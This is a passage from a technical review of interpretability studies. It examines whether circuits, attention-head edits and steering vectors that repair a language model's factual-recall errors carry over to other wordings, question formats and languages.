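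Adding an adverb after "cabinet" was a much smaller change but did more damage, cutting the circuit's effect from 83% to 42%. Extra adjectives, an introductory phrase or a longer middle section left it at 81–88%, so the size of a rewording doesn't reliably predict its effect on the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons, which turn the subject's number into a verb form, may work only directly after a noun phrase. After an adverb, the model may still carry the number to the end of the sentence but use other neurons to choose the verb. It would then be using the same stored information by a different route, as the first view describes.

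### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits always mean different mechanisms, though they didn't test rewording. They gave the model a list of unrelated words, then some other words, then the start of the list again, and the model had to copy the next word from the list. They kept this task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

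They used ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions (four ranges of word frequency and a mixture). Three independent searches for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same condition. The average Jaccard index was 0.366 across conditions, while two searches within the same condition, using different words and sequences, gave 0.385. Circuits from one such search also worked just as well on the data from another, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original. The low overlap across conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

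Edges that appeared in only one condition also improved accuracy in the others. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges shared by all conditions, the other conditions gained 81–97% as much accuracy as the condition the edges came from. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

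The edges shared by all five conditions recovered much less, ranging from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the model having many interchangeable connections, of which each search keeps a somewhat arbitrary selection. If even one search keeps a substitute for an edge, that edge no longer appears in every circuit and is excluded from the shared set.

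*Query Circuits* (2025) is one of the few studies to compare true paraphrases, though again for IOI. For one randomly chosen prompt, it compared 500-edge circuits from several paraphrases with the circuit for the whole task. All of them shared 66 edges, which the study treats as preliminary support for a shared mechanism. If the model has many substitutes, few edges will be common to every circuit, so an overlap of 66 out of 500 could still fit that interpretation.

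A method that finds the same function everywhere might be unable to detect a real difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules. One word at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or give one it had memorised. In six models, disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling MLP layers impaired only recall of memorised answers, so the two rules used different components.

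In these models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The components specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least in four-layer models built to have them. Two wordings of a fact probably share more than these two rules did, and a partial difference would be harder to detect.

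Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, where edges specific to one frequency range were again 94–99% as useful for the others. Wu and colleagues had found substantial overlap within template groups but almost none between them on the same kind of task. The findings are compatible, since Makou's team varied word frequency and Wu's varied the template. The contrast between template groups is closer to the result for the two trained rules than to the small differences between frequency ranges. The template groups in GPT-2 small probably differ in mechanism, but a transfer test would be much better evidence.

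Transfer tests can also be too lenient. Many studies restore the whole output of every component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including connections that were excluded during the search. In Pythia-1.4B, this added 85 percentage points to the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions. Under such a test, nearly any two wordings would seem to share a mechanism.

### High overlap between unrelated tasks

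High overlap can also occur when the computations differ. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits in five models for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. They first treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units and used EAP-IG to select the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

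The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Finding that the same MLP layer matters for two wordings of a fact is therefore weak evidence that the wordings use the same mechanism, because that layer may matter for almost everything the model does.

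The choice of method affected overlap more than the choice of task did. Circuits that EAP-IG and a second attribution method found for the same task had an overlap index of 0.23. Overlap figures from studies that use different methods are therefore not comparable.

The result was the opposite when the units were single neurons. Disabling a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 29 percentage points more than disabling those of other tasks. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. Neurons therefore normally vary this much between prompts for the same task. Chen and colleagues found that different neurons matter for different wordings of a fact, but this suggests different mechanisms only if the variation exceeds that normal level.

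*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 Large for each of 200 factual questions and compared all 19,900 pairs. The circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same size. Two wordings of the Canberra fact could therefore have similar circuits just because both are factual questions, so their overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between circuits for different facts, as with knowledge neurons.

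### Shared judgments and separate output formats

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares circuits across output formats in tasks where a model evaluates text. Models can give conflicting verdicts when the format changes. For example, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity score of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

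Using the same texts, the study found one circuit for ratings and another for labels such as yes or no. Of the 17 attention heads it analysed on a grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 were in both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the label circuit. The heads specific to one format were typically in late layers. Three kinds of causal test, including one that moved activations between formats, pointed to the same shared components. The study concludes that the model forms one judgment and that the inconsistency arises when late components convert it into the required format.

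The first view predicts this pattern for facts, with a shared store and separate routes to the output. A repair to one of the late heads could correct the rating and leave the yes-or-no answer wrong. But a judgment about a text in the prompt is not a stored fact, so the same division may not hold for recall.

Within a single format, rewording the instruction changed the circuits little more than drawing new data did, but renaming the prompt's field labels changed them noticeably more. Researchers testing whether a repair survives rewording should therefore test several kinds of change separately, since an average could hide one that matters.

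### Testing wordings of the same fact

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) addresses the question about facts more directly than the other studies. It reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks, and that this holds broadly for facts from the model's original training. This finding favours the two views on which the mechanisms differ, but it doesn't show which of the two is right. Parameters that matter for only one format may store a separate copy of the fact, or they may only convert a fact from a shared store into the kind of answer the format requires.

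Functional transfer is more relevant to this dispute than overlap. Circuits that do the same work can share few components, and circuits for unrelated tasks can share many. A transfer test checks whether the components that produce an answer under one wording can also produce it under another, which is much closer to what a repair needs.

A failed transfer could mean that the model looks up the fact differently for the two wordings, or that it extracts the fact differently. To tell which, researchers could run the second wording with the lookup edges from the first wording's circuit and the extraction edges from the second's. If the model still gives the answer, the second wording can work with the first wording's lookup edges, and the failure came from extraction, which is consistent with the first view. If it doesn't, but restoring the second wording's own lookup edges brings the answer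 back, the wordings probably depend on different lookup components. Repeating the test with lookup edges from an unrelated fact would show how much of any success is due to components that all factual questions use.

A successful test shows only that a set of edges is enough to recall the fact when the rest of the network is corrupted. The intact model may use a different set, particularly if it stores more than one copy of the fact.

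Recall errors are also hard to trace, because a circuit has to reproduce behaviour the model actually shows. For this reason, Franco and colleagues traced only prompts the model had answered correctly, and Rai and colleagues left out tasks on which a model did badly. If a prompt asking for Australia's capital produces "Sydney", it has no working circuit for "Canberra". Researchers can instead patch activations from a wording that works into the one that fails. If copying the activations at "Australia" is enough to restore "Canberra", the model can still extract the fact under the failing wording, and the fault lies in lookup or earlier. If the answer returns only when they copy activations from the later attention heads, the fault is more likely in extraction.

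## Whether attention-head repairs survive new wordings and question formats

Applying a repair found on one wording to another is a more direct test than comparing circuits. For attention heads, the best-documented case is a repair that stops a model from copying a false answer from its prompt. Two other teams have since repeated it with new wordings, subjects and models.

### Scaling up a few attention weights

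In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CounterFact to build prompts that put a false statement before an unfinished sentence about the same fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Over 10,000 prompts, the true answer beat the false one only 4% of the time in GPT-2 small and 30% of the time in Pythia-6.9B. The prompts produce many cases in which a model can recall a fact but gives another answer, although "Google" is arguably the right response to "Redefine".

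To find the heads involved, the team converted each head's output at the final position directly into logits and compared the two answers:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}_{\text{head}}(\text{false}) - \text{logit}_{\text{head}}(\text{true})$$

A negative value means the head favours the true answer. Two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small accounted for about 70% of the negative contributions. Both attended mainly to "Google", and they helped "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

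The repair strengthens this effect. If *i* is the final position and *j* the position of the false answer, it multiplies the head's attention weight between them:

$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha A_{ij}$$

With α = 5, whatever the head reads at "Google" counts five times as much. The other weights stay the same, because the change comes after the model has scaled all the weights to add up to 1. Ortu and colleagues tried four values of α, and 5 worked best. Changing two weights in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-6.9B was enough for the true answer to win about half the time in both models.

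The recovery rates differed more than these results suggest. GPT-2 small gained 46 of a possible 96 percentage points, so the repair fixed at least 48% of its errors. Pythia gained 20 of a possible 70, so the repair fixed at least 29%. These are minimums because the totals show only the net gain, and the repair may also have made some correct answers wrong.

The prompts were also flawed. The team had meant to include only facts that the models could complete correctly without the false statement. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that this held for 9,137 of Pythia's 10,000 prompts but only 5,179 of GPT-2 small's. Many of GPT-2 small's apparent recall errors may therefore have involved facts it had not learned. They then tested the repair on 6,098 prompts whose facts GPT-2 small did complete correctly, and true answers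 rose from 304 (5%) to 2,722 (45%). Unlearned facts were therefore not the main reason the original repair stopped at about half.

### Other wordings of the prompt

Dotsinski and colleagues then replaced the word "Redefine" and applied the same repair to the same two heads. With "Validate", the true answer's share rose from 6% to 50%, but with "Review" it rose only from 2% to 31%. The choice of word changed how well the repair worked, even though these words have nothing to do with phones or companies.

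*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the repair on three sentence forms: the original, one such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and one that begins "Many people know iPhone". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer before and after the repair with α = 5.

| False statement | Original form next | "Consider" next | "Many people know" next |
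|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 4% → 50% | 6% → 62% | 7% → 61% |
| "Consider" | 22% → 77% | 0.5% → 29% | 3% → 56% |
| "Many people know" | 19% → 70% | 8% → 61% | 0.1% → 30% |

The repair helped in all nine combinations. It worked best when the two sentences had different forms, and worst when both had the same new form. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences make the model more likely to copy, so the repair has to be stronger. With "Consider" in both sentences, raising α to 10 increased the result from 29% to 45%. Much of the shortfall with "Consider" came from the repair being too weak rather than from the choice of heads, as the third view would predict. With "Many people know" in both sentences, the same change in α raised the result only from 30% to 33%.

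They also applied the change to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. At moderate strengths, GPT-2 small mostly kept copying, so the original two heads have a special role in this task.

For the question format, Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false statement but followed it with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This rewording alone brought GPT-2 small to 50% true answers, about as many as the repair had achieved on the original prompts, though the two sets of prompts cover partly different facts. The table compares the number of answers of each kind before and after the repair.

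| Prompt | True answer | Copied false answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Original, after | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question, before | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, after | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Dotsinski and colleagues report that 94% of answers to the questions were true after the repair, but this figure excludes 1,403 answers that were neither true nor copied. Including them lowers it to 64%. The repair increased the number of true answers by 593, or 27% of the earlier errors, compared with 42% on the original prompts. It removed copied answers more thoroughly on the questions than on the original prompts, but the model often replaced them with other wrong answers.

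### Recalling facts or suppressing copies

The two heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether the copied answer is true or false. Campregher and colleagues replaced each false answer in the prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right result. If the heads favoured facts, strengthening them should then do no harm. Instead, it lowered GPT-2 small's share of right answers to below 90% with α = 5 and below 70% with α = 10. Pythia also fell below 70% with α = 10, mostly producing words such as "the" or "also" instead of the answer.

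Even the repair's successes are often weak evidence that the model recalled a stored fact. In 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts, the true answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Honda Aviator". With α = 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on 23% of the rest. On the rest, 45% of its answers were neither the true one nor the copied one. Once the repair had suppressed the copied answer, such as "Google", the model may often have just taken the company name from the subject. Pythia depended less on such hints. On prompts without them, the repair raised its share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

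The hints probably explain much of the difference Dotsinski and colleagues found between topics. Vehicles and computers made up more than half of the dataset, and product names in both areas often begin with the company's name. After the repair, the model gave the true answer more often than the copied one for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. It still gave the copied answer more often in every other category, including arts and entertainment, where the questions tend to be about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language.

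Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses different heads for different topics. Their sorted prompts included facts that the model could not complete, so these gaps may also have contributed to the results. A second dataset without such facts showed little improvement in most categories, but it had only 228 prompts.

Campregher and colleagues found better evidence for differences between topics in Pythia. Some heads mattered a lot for one kind of answer, such as organisations, and hardly at all for others. Two heads favoured copying for some kinds of answer and the true answer for others, so their effects averaged close to zero over the whole dataset. A search that averages over all prompts would miss these two heads. Strengthening them might help with one topic and harm another, but the team did not test this.

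The method had less success in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where Dotsinski and colleagues searched for suitable heads afresh instead of reusing the GPT-2 repair. They found one head that clearly favoured copying, while many heads each gave the true answer a little support. Turning off the copying head, or multiplying the relevant attention of the two most helpful heads by 5, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either Llama spreads this work over more heads, or converting each head's output directly into logits misses the ones that matter. Activation patching might have found other heads.

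### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Researchers can also repair a model's answer to a prompt by disabling an attention head and then restoring its activation. If the right answer comes back, the head may carry a particular step of the computation. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether such a head could carry the same step into another prompt.

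The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal harmed one kind of task more than the others, then used probes to check whether their activations contained readable information about the task. Next, Quirke disabled a head, restored its original activation in either the question or the answer, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. These repairs undo damage that the researcher caused, not recall errors that arise without intervention.

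The final test copies a head's activation from one prompt into another. If the head's activation on "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" carries the instruction to add, copying it into "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" should change the answer from 2:00 to 8:00. Quirke required a change in the top-ranked answer, because many interventions shift the scores a little without changing which answer ranks first.

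A shift towards 8:00 could have other causes, so Quirke added several controls:

- In the same-computation control, which matches the context, the activation comes from a differently worded prompt that requires the same operation as the target. It brings no new operation with it, so any effect must come from something else in the prompt.
- In the same-answer control, the two prompts require different operations but have the same answer. An effect here suggests that the activation carries information about the answer.
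- Random changes of the same size show how much any disturbance of that strength would move the scores.

The controls were needed to interpret one head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Restoring the head's activation in the question repaired 82% of the damage on clock-time problems. Moving that activation from an addition problem to a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But the same-computation control raised it by 1.34, so the head was moving general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

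About 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full set of tests, and none of them showed clean transfer. Some of the attention heads tested had repaired almost all the damage on their own prompts. For example, a Mistral head repaired all the damage on date problems, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001.

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke tested it on two cases where a movable instruction was known to exist. In Qwen, adding a vector that represents a task raised success from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt clearly stated the opposite task. The other case was a tiny transformer trained from scratch to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a model with a compact, movable instruction. Moving it changed the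 answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control.

The main test required an attention head in a large model to override a clear instruction, and neither case met that requirement. Quirke therefore does not claim that large models lack movable instructions. The tests left out MLP layers and used fixed templates with 25 questions per task. They included questions about facts only to check that the chosen heads were specific to their tasks.

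Repairing a recall error on a new wording should be easier than passing this test, because both wordings call for the same fact and the repair doesn't have to override an instruction. The results still count against the common inference that a head carries the instruction if restoring it repairs the answer. A head that gets the model to complete "The capital of Australia is" correctly again may carry the instruction to find a capital, or only information about that prompt. A comparable test would move the head's activation into "The largest city in Australia is" and check whether "Canberra" replaces "Sydney" more often than under the controls.

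### The 9.11 error

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports a repair to an error that depends on the question format, though the task is comparing numbers rather than recalling facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly named the larger number when the prompt was "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:". When the labels "Q:" and "A:" surrounded the same question, it always chose 9.11. In its normal chat format, it made this mistake at least 95% of the time.

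Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the simple format into the Q&A format, and the model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. Copying a complete layer produced gibberish, and copying the attention output of layer 9 or 11 didn't help. Copying layer 10's attention output in the other direction, from the Q&A format into the simple one, produced the error.

The model always chose its most probable token, so the 1,000 trials largely repeat one calculation on one question and are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would be. Sandoval also reports that any 8 of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough to repair the answer and that no combination of odd-numbered heads works. According to the introduction, however, the repair needs all 32 heads, and a figure shows single even-numbered heads repairing the answer. These statements cannot all be true,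 so the claim about even and odd heads needs an independent check.

Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The model answered three of them correctly in both formats, which left two errors to repair:

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Worked |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
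| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |

The article reports that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears and gives a figure of 80% of pairs, but the repair worked on only one of the two errors. The failure on the other is hard to interpret because the repair requires a correct run to copy from, and the simple format may not have provided one for 10.9 and 10.11.

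Sandoval changed the format around the question but not its wording, so the results don't show whether the repair would work for "Which number is larger?" or with the two numbers in reverse order. The method copies activations from a run of the same question, so even a success on a new pair would be a new repair rather than a transfer of the original one. A stricter test would save the activations from the question about 9.8 and 9.11 and use them on another pair.

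### Vectors that carry the question format

Many weight edits that had seemed successful on the original wording failed on multiple-choice questions. These questions are also a problem for repairs that add a vector to the activations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this with simple relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in two Llama and two Qwen models. They gave the models examples of each relation in English, in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions.

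Researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads with the largest effect on the answers, then added up those heads' average outputs to get a function vector for each relation and format. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and multiple choice were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. Yet each made the model carry out the same task in its own format.

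One test gave Llama-3.1-70B examples of opposites, then examples of translation into French, then the word "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation. Adding the function vector for opposites taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the model favour French opposites instead, and the vector from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. A repair found on multiple-choice questions could similarly push a model towards the layout of an answer rather than its content.

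Opiełka and colleagues also used a second method to select heads, choosing those whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. The vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35–54 points in all three cases. They were usually weaker than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They might strengthen a relation the model is already using, but they probably couldn't supply a missing one.

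Copying activations directly between formats still identified the same heads. This suggests that a function vector can fail in a new format even when it comes from the right heads, because those heads need a different signal there. The third view describes the same problem for factual recall, but these experiments concern relations given by examples, where the model doesn't have to look up a fact about a particular subject.

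The evidence on new formats is also mixed for truthfulness. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applied steering settings from multiple-choice tests to open-ended answers. Steering still moved sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in the intended direction. But the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so even the vector meant to reduce false statements slightly increased them.

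The model may represent truth differently in different formats, which could partly explain why repairs are hard to carry over to new ones. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from lies. The probes worked well in short conversations but poorly in longer ones where other text followed the lie. Probes only read activations, but a steering vector that uses the same direction to change them could have the same problem.

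### Heads that carry a user's opinion

In at least one case, the same attention heads matter across many formats. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by adding "I believe the answer is (B)". The model's wrong answers after such a suggestion are therefore recall errors.

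The researchers copied each head's output from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this revealed two groups of heads. Heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved whichever answer the model was about to give. A smaller group in earlier layers carried the user's opinion to the final position before retrieval began. Disabling a few of these early heads removed most of the errors and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

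They repeated the patching in three other formats: open trivia questions, conversations in which the user objected to the model's first answer and proposed another, and opinions that described an answer without naming it. In each format, 8 of the 10 most important early heads were the same as in the original format. The early layers have 544 heads, so two random sets of 10 would share about 0.2 heads on average.

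This repair has a more general target than the one for "Redefine" prompts. The early heads carry the user's opinion that causes the error, however it is worded, whereas the GPT-2 heads suppress copied text whether or not it is wrong. Both repairs act on a misleading influence in the prompt, so neither would apply if a model completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" without being misled.

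The overlap fell to 4 heads out of 10 when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered specifically here contained information about the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers think these heads suppress it. Disabling the opinion heads might therefore not fix many of these errors. Chen, Ying and colleagues report the effect of disabling heads only for the original multiple-choice format. In the other formats they patched heads one at a time, which supports the diagnosis but does not show how many errors the full repair would fix.

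## Whether one repair can serve several languages

A repair that makes a model complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" may not correct its completion of "La capitale de l'Australie est". Translation usually changes more than rewording does, because the subject may have another name, perhaps in another script, and the right answer may be a different word. One repair could still serve both languages if the model recalls the fact in the same way for each and only its first and last layers depend on the language. Several teams have proposed that models work this way, and one has used the idea to design repairs.

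### The English-centred pathway

On this account, early layers turn the question into a form that depends little on the language it was asked in. Middle layers recall the answer, often in a form closest to its English name, and late layers convert it into the language of the question. If a question in French asks for Thailand's main religion, "Buddhism" should rank above "bouddhisme" in the middle layers and fall below it near the end.

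Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which takes the vector at the final position after each layer and converts it into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. They built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and tested each model on the languages it supports. In LLaMA2, the right answer rose in the ranking from about layer 12, in English and in the language of the question. At layer 28, the English answer began to fall while the answer in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, the same split came at layer 19.

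In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the final-position vectors for questions in English and in other languages peaked at around 0.8. Vectors for questions about different relations began to diverge at about layer 9. Those for questions about the same relation but different subjects diverged from layer 12 in LLaMA2, while those for questions about the same fact stayed close until layer 28. The vectors therefore shared both the relation and the answer across languages.

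The shared stage is not always English. When the question was in Chinese, the leading tokens in the middle and upper layers of LLaMA2, whose training data was 89.7% English, were mostly English. In BLOOM, whose training data was 31.3% English, the leading tokens were a mixture of English, French, Spanish and similar languages.

Wang and colleagues then looked at recall errors, meaning questions that the models answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The right answer still rose through the middle layers, and the failure came in the last ones. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto". Translation alone would not easily explain this mistake, so the late layers may also have added an association learned from Chinese text. To repair such errors, the team replaced the final layers' computation with a linear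 shortcut, which improved accuracy and consistency between languages.

### When the model sets the output language

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, put the steps in a different order. They studied XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, using only facts the models recalled correctly. They copied the vector at the final position from an English prompt into a prompt in another language, rather than only reading it.

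The copied vector worked like an instruction that the model applied to whatever subject the new prompt contained. In XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text from left to right, this instruction formed in two steps, specifying first the relation and then the output language. After both steps, the model applied the instruction to the subject and produced the answer.

Both teams conclude that models process the subject and the relation in much the same way across languages, but they disagree about attribute extraction. Wang and colleagues argue that the model extracts the answer first and then converts it into the target language. Fierro and colleagues argue that the language is already set when extraction begins, so extraction depends on it. On either account, a repair to fact lookup should help in every language. A repair to extraction found in English should also help in French if Wang and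 colleagues are right, but it may not if Fierro and colleagues are right.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, since LLaMA2 was trained mostly on English, while XGLM and EuroLLM were designed for many languages. The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. It maps every vector to tokens, and "Ottawa" may just be the nearest token to a representation of the city that isn't specific to any language.

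Fierro and colleagues also found that late MLP layers did much of the extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM, except in English, where attention did most of it, as in GPT-2 XL. A search for repairs limited to attention heads could therefore miss part of the extraction in other languages.

### Two kinds of error

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used the pathway to diagnose failures and then to design repairs. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Their dataset has 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 entries. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency, an animal's biological class and a musician's instrument.

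The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English questions correctly. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens at layer 21 to divide the errors into two kinds. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first among the tokens at that layer, but the model lost it during conversion to the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer did not rank first, which they interpret as a failure to retrieve it.

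The division of errors depends on the layer. By their own counts, the English answer led in 12% of the errors at layer 20, 25% at layer 22 and 51% at layer 26. They also matched tokens generously, counting any token that was part of the answer's spelling. The English stage does not seem essential either, since no English answer led at layer 21 in 123 of the 508 cases where the final answer was correct.

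Some errors in the larger group may not be recall errors. The model's accuracy in English was only 61% on the questions set aside for testing, so it may not have stored many of these facts.

### The translation vector

When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answer and asked for a translation, it succeeded 56.1% of the time, so it could translate many answers that it failed to give in the recall task. MLP layers 22 to 27 did most of the conversion from English in both tasks, but their neuron activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two. The team concluded that the model uses these layers less effectively in recall, and looked for a vector that would make recall more like translation.

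They took the activations at the final position for a set *T* of translation prompts and a set *C* of recall prompts, averaged each set, and subtracted:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p\in T} h_p^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p\in C} h_p^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ for prompt *p*. The repair adds this difference to the final position of every recall prompt, and it worked best at layer 21.

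The conversion rate is the share of questions answered correctly among those for which the English answer had appeared. Averaged across the five languages with equal weight, it rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. Counted by question, it started at 49.5% and rose by about 18 points. Answers spelled the same in both languages, such as "Paris", explain little of the gain, which was still 16.7 points without them.

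Chinese had the most striking change, from 0% to 67%. A rate of zero suggests a problem other than poor translation. In Chinese, the words for "The official language of Canada is" can also begin a question ending in "what". Lu and colleagues mention that the leading token before the repair was often meaningless, such as "WHAT", and that a real answer often replaced it afterwards. The vector may therefore have helped partly by making the model give an answer instead of completing the question.

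### The recall vector

The second repair targets the larger group of errors. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the leading token at the final position for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of non-English ones. Lu and colleagues also disabled the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English. This badly impaired the model's answers to non-English questions it had previously got right, but had almost no effect on those it had got wrong. They concluded that the failing prompts made too little use of the English recall mechanism.

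Putting five solved examples before the question made the non-English prompts behave more like English ones. To get the same effect without examples, the team averaged the final-position activations over all training prompts that had five examples in front of them. They added this average to the residual stream of prompts without examples, and it worked best at layer 3 with double strength:

$$h^{(3)} \leftarrow h^{(3)} + 2\,\bar{h}^{(3)}_{\text{five examples}}$$

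With the vector in place, disabling the English heads reduced performance on the questions the model had previously failed. The table gives the model's accuracy with each repair.

| Language | No repair | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2% | 25% | 36% | 42% |
| Japanese | 6% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Korean | 10% | 24% | 29% | 29% |
| French | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
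| Spanish | 36% | 41% | 54% | 53% |
| English | 61% | 59% | 72% | 64% |

Lu and colleagues report that the two vectors together added 19 points on average and up to 37.6 points in the weakest language. The gains in the table are slightly larger and amount to a recovery rate of at least 26% outside English. The recall vector alone produced most of the gain, and the translation vector added only about two points on average.

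The vectors also worked on relations that the team had not used to derive them. On these relations, they did about as well as fine-tuning and clearly better than a three-step prompt that has the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. The three-step prompt often failed because errors from each step added up. For example, a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* became an English question about the cathedral, and the model answered "Latin".

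On the KLAR questions, which are worded differently, the vectors improved accuracy in 11 of 12 languages, including some that were not in the team's own dataset. They also improved accuracy in most languages in a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

### What the vectors repair

These repairs work for several languages and many relations, but it is unclear what they correct, because each vector improved the step that the other was meant to fix. The translation vector, which should mainly improve conversion if the two diagnoses are right, raised the share of Japanese questions for which the English answer appeared from 12% to 24%. The recall vector, which should mainly improve retrieval of the English answer, raised the conversion rate in Chinese from 0% to 59%. It also raised accuracy on English questions by 11 points, although these need no conversion and already use the English mechanism.

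A simpler explanation is that both vectors help the model identify the task. Five solved examples in the prompt also do this, and Lu and colleagues found that they work better than the vectors. If so, many of these errors came from prompts that did not make the task clear, and a clearer prompt might have fixed them.

A vector added at layer 3 can affect every later attention head and MLP layer, so the vectors do not single out one component either. The tests with disabled heads show that the English heads take part in the repaired recall, but other components may be just as important.

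The experiments are also weaker evidence of transfer between languages than they might seem. The shared translation vector worked about as well as the ones Lu and colleagues derived for individual languages, but it was an average over all the languages, including the one under test. A stricter test would be to derive the vector from French prompts alone and apply it to Korean. The KLAR results come closest to this, because some of the languages were new.

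### Neurons that serve a fact in every language

*One Mind, Many Tongues* makes the more specific claim that certain MLP neurons help express a fact in every language. It builds on the knowledge-neuron thesis and uses 7,849 facts in seven languages, with several wordings in each. It studies mBERT, mGPT, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

The method first scores each neuron with a version of integrated gradients. For each language *k*, it then combines the neuron's scores over the wordings into a single score, $s_k$, in the same way as the consistency-aware method for English wordings. It rescales these scores and repeats the step across languages, so that a neuron ranks high if it matters to a similar degree in all of them:

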